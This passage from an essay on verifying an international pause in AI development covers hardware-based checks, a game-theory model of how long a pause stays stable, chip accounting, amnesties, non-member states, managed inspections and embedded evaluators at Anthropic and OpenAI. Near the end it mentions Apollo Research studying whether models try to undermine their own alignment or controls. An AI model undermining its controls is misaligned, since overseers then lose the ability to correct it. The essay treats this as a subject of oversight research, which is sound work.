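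The proposed way around this is limited-disclosure measurement, in which equipment at the data center would examine confidential information and show inspectors only whether it matched the state's declaration, much as the missile sensor did. Baker and colleagues describe three versions: security features inside the chips that log their work, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. With the sensors, a small cluster of computers that both sides trusted could rerun parts of a declared training run to check whether the results matched.

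Nobody has built or seriously tested many of these devices, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until there is substantial further research. Their other three approaches, which rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff, could start sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. Chip-based checks would also require a government to trust hardware that its rival's companies may have designed.

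### How long a pause can last

Checks that are adequate when an agreement begins may not remain so. The economist Li Gan shows why in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries that pause work on more capable AI. The paper was partly motivated by the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified American-Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040.

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so their total computing capacity doubles every six months. The gap in ability stays the same, but a secret project launched later in the pause would have more chips and move faster. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it began after a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart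 its work within that time.

In the game, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1 from an open race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time, but only 1 if it does, because the race resumes. Cheating stops being the better choice when the chance of discovery reaches about 32%, because its expected value is then 1 + 2.2 × 0.68, or about 2.5, the same as for a mutual pause.

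To keep that chance at 32% as the time shrinks, the two countries must monitor more intensively, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. At the cost Gan assumes, monitoring reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs only 6.9 months to catch up. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation can never start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation is worth more to each and can last until month 25.5.

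Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the payoffs behind these dates, so the dates should not guide anyone drafting a treaty. The decline in response time is more reliable, because in every variation Gan tried in which a country had any time to respond at the start, it had less after two years. 32% deters a state only because cheating is then no better than complying, and a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

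Monitoring also fails to deter cheating if the country that discovers it would not respond. Gan tried a version in which racing from the start carried an 80% chance of catastrophe. For the first six months, the leader would have preferred to stay paused and fall behind rather than restart, so its threat to restart was not credible.

Opacity about how a rival makes progress could matter more than opacity about how much it has made. In the main example, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. These help less as the gap closes, which is why the follower needs 12 months to make up a 6-month lag. If the share were 41%, with the same lag and initial speed, cooperation could last only until month 2.5. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, cooperation could not start. The dispute over how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from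 distillation therefore matters for how long a pause could safely last, although distillation is only one way ideas spread.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the security lost when monitoring reveals secrets. If we assume that this loss grows in proportion to monitoring, we can add it to Gan's figure of 27 per unit of monitoring. A loss of 13 per unit would end cooperation after about 6 months instead of 18.9, and a loss of more than 20 would make any agreement impossible.

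### When nobody counted at the start

Inspectors usually begin with a declaration of what exists and then track changes. No government has given its rivals a full account of its AI chips, so the first inspectors would have to reconstruct the history of each country's stock from manufacturers' sales, customs records and electricity use. Inspectors did something similar with South Africa's uranium.

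As with the uranium, a small percentage error can hide a lot. Suppose records show that a country received a million advanced chips, give or take 5%, and it declares 960,000. The missing 40,000 could be broken, resold or hidden. If they were like DeepSeek's chips and worked together as efficiently, they could repeat the training of its V3 model in about three days.

A hidden stock of chips matters less over time. Uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, but a stock of old chips soon becomes small compared with the supply of newer ones, provided inspectors can watch the factories that make new chips. A model trained before the agreement is a worse problem because it is only a set of files, and an inspector could search every data center without finding a hidden copy. Inspectors can also lose track of a stock they once counted accurately, as happened with Iran's uranium.

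States could prepare for a possible agreement by creating sealed records now. A government would encrypt a list of its chips and large training runs and give its rivals a digital fingerprint of the file, which reveals nothing about the contents. If they reached an agreement years later, the government could open the file. The fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered the list, but not that the list was complete. Governments would also have to start before they knew whether they wanted an agreement.

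### When honesty looks like guilt

A government may not know how many chips its companies, universities and armed forces own, so it may make an honest mistake in its declaration. If it corrects the mistake late, it still faces the same cheater's dilemma that Iraq did.

How others should interpret a correction depends on how often cheating and honest states make one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state in ten is cheating, and that half of the cheaters make a partial correction when they fear exposure. Honest states fear the reaction, so only 5% of them correct anything. A state that makes a correction then has a 53% chance of being a cheater. If an amnesty led 30% of honest states to make corrections, that chance would fall to 16%.

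An amnesty for first declarations would give every state a period, perhaps two years, in which it could add to its account without penalty. Albania's experience with chemical disarmament offers some encouragement. In 2002, eight years after ratifying the treaty banning chemical weapons, Albania found an old stock of them in its bunkers. It declared them, and other countries helped to destroy them. Syria amended its first declaration many times after 2013, and inspectors took this as a sign that it was still hiding something. Albania, unlike Syria, had a believable explanation and no recent record of using such weapons. An amnesty can remove the formal penalty for a late addition, but other governments will still take into account what they have learned about the state.

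For AI, an amnesty would also have to cover smuggling. A Chinese company that had obtained chips in violation of American export controls would not declare them if doing so could lead to sanctions. The United States would therefore have to forgive these violations, which would reward the companies that committed them and might encourage others to stockpile chips before the deadline.

### A state that stays outside

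Two countries might agree to pause AI development while a third continues. The third would break no promise, just as Israel broke none by staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it would have no obligation to accept inspections. The two countries could monitor it only through intelligence gathering.

The earlier invented example shows how little doubt can undermine an agreement. The agreement saved each member 10, but the openness needed to detect cheating took away 9, leaving a net gain of 1. Suppose a member would lose 40 if an outsider overtook it because of the pause. If the member puts the chance of this above 2.5%, its expected loss is more than 1 and the agreement is no longer worth having. This can happen even if the outsider has no serious AI program, as long as the members cannot rule one out.

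Naval treaties of the 1930s dealt with outsiders by letting members exceed the limits if a nonmember did. In 1936, after Japan walked out of the talks, Britain, France and the United States agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons. In February 1938 they asked Japan whether it was building anything bigger. Japan refused to say, and by the end of June the three had raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. They had guessed correctly, since Japan was building two battleships of more than 60,000 tons, but its silence would have had the same effect if it had been building nothing. Spies could see that Japan was building large ships but not how large, which qualifies Coe and Vaynman's point that spies could monitor warships.

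A similar clause would let members of an AI agreement join without fear of being stuck in it, but an outsider could then restart the race by refusing to answer a question. Alternatively, members could make joining attractive by offering chips or access to their models, much as countries that accept nuclear safeguards get technical help. The offer is worth less, though, while companies give good models away.

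### Inspectors whom nobody trusts

Inspectors can spy on the state they inspect, as some did in Iraq. One way to reduce this risk is managed access, which lets the host restrict what inspectors see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The host may cover sensitive equipment, put away unrelated papers and limit inspectors to certain rooms, which the inspectors choose at random. Under similar rules at an AI laboratory, inspectors might see the power meters and a sample of the records of computing jobs, but not the code.

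But the host decides what counts as sensitive, so managed access works badly where it matters most. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so there is also no record to judge that procedure by. A government that asked for one might be proved wrong in public or have to reveal how it had learned about the site.

Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Such a rule would discourage stalling, but it would also punish a state that had complied and was protecting some other secret.

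In principle, a trusted intermediary could remove the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman identify two ways this can fail. A state may expect the intermediary to favor its rival and keep quiet about the rival's cheating, or it may expect the rival to plant spies among the intermediary's staff. AI adds the worry that a spy with access to a model's files can steal the model itself, whereas a spy on a nuclear inspection team can steal a location or a design.

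### Assessors inside AI companies

The closest thing AI has to a trusted intermediary is an arrangement between American companies and outside evaluators that began in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outsiders employee-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him calling this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

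In October, Anthropic began an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in which six METR employees received company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Its examples were compute and training information, which an international agreement would most need to check.

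The terms on redaction varied even between METR and Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any part of the review, though Anthropic removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, but METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed material. The embedded team has stronger rights. Anthropic cannot veto its reports, though it can still require narrow redactions.

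The right to describe redactions would be worth copying in a treaty, because it lets readers who cannot see a secret learn whether a conclusion depends on it. METR also used its freedom to disagree. It accepted Anthropic's judgment that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. In November, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement has a set scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Six people from Apollo have four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work.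 Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the program fell short of the promise. If a company that volunteered for scrutiny narrows it within two months, a government under pressure from a rival would probably narrow it further.

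Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that assessors should try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. This suits a state with secrets, because an inspector who answers one agreed question reveals less than one who describes the whole facility. But someone has to choose the claims, and a developer would prefer claims that are easy to support.

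Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, because METR has too few staff, they have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. An agreement between states would have the opposite problem, because China and the United States would each have to admit people the other trusted, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI admitted people they already trusted themselves.
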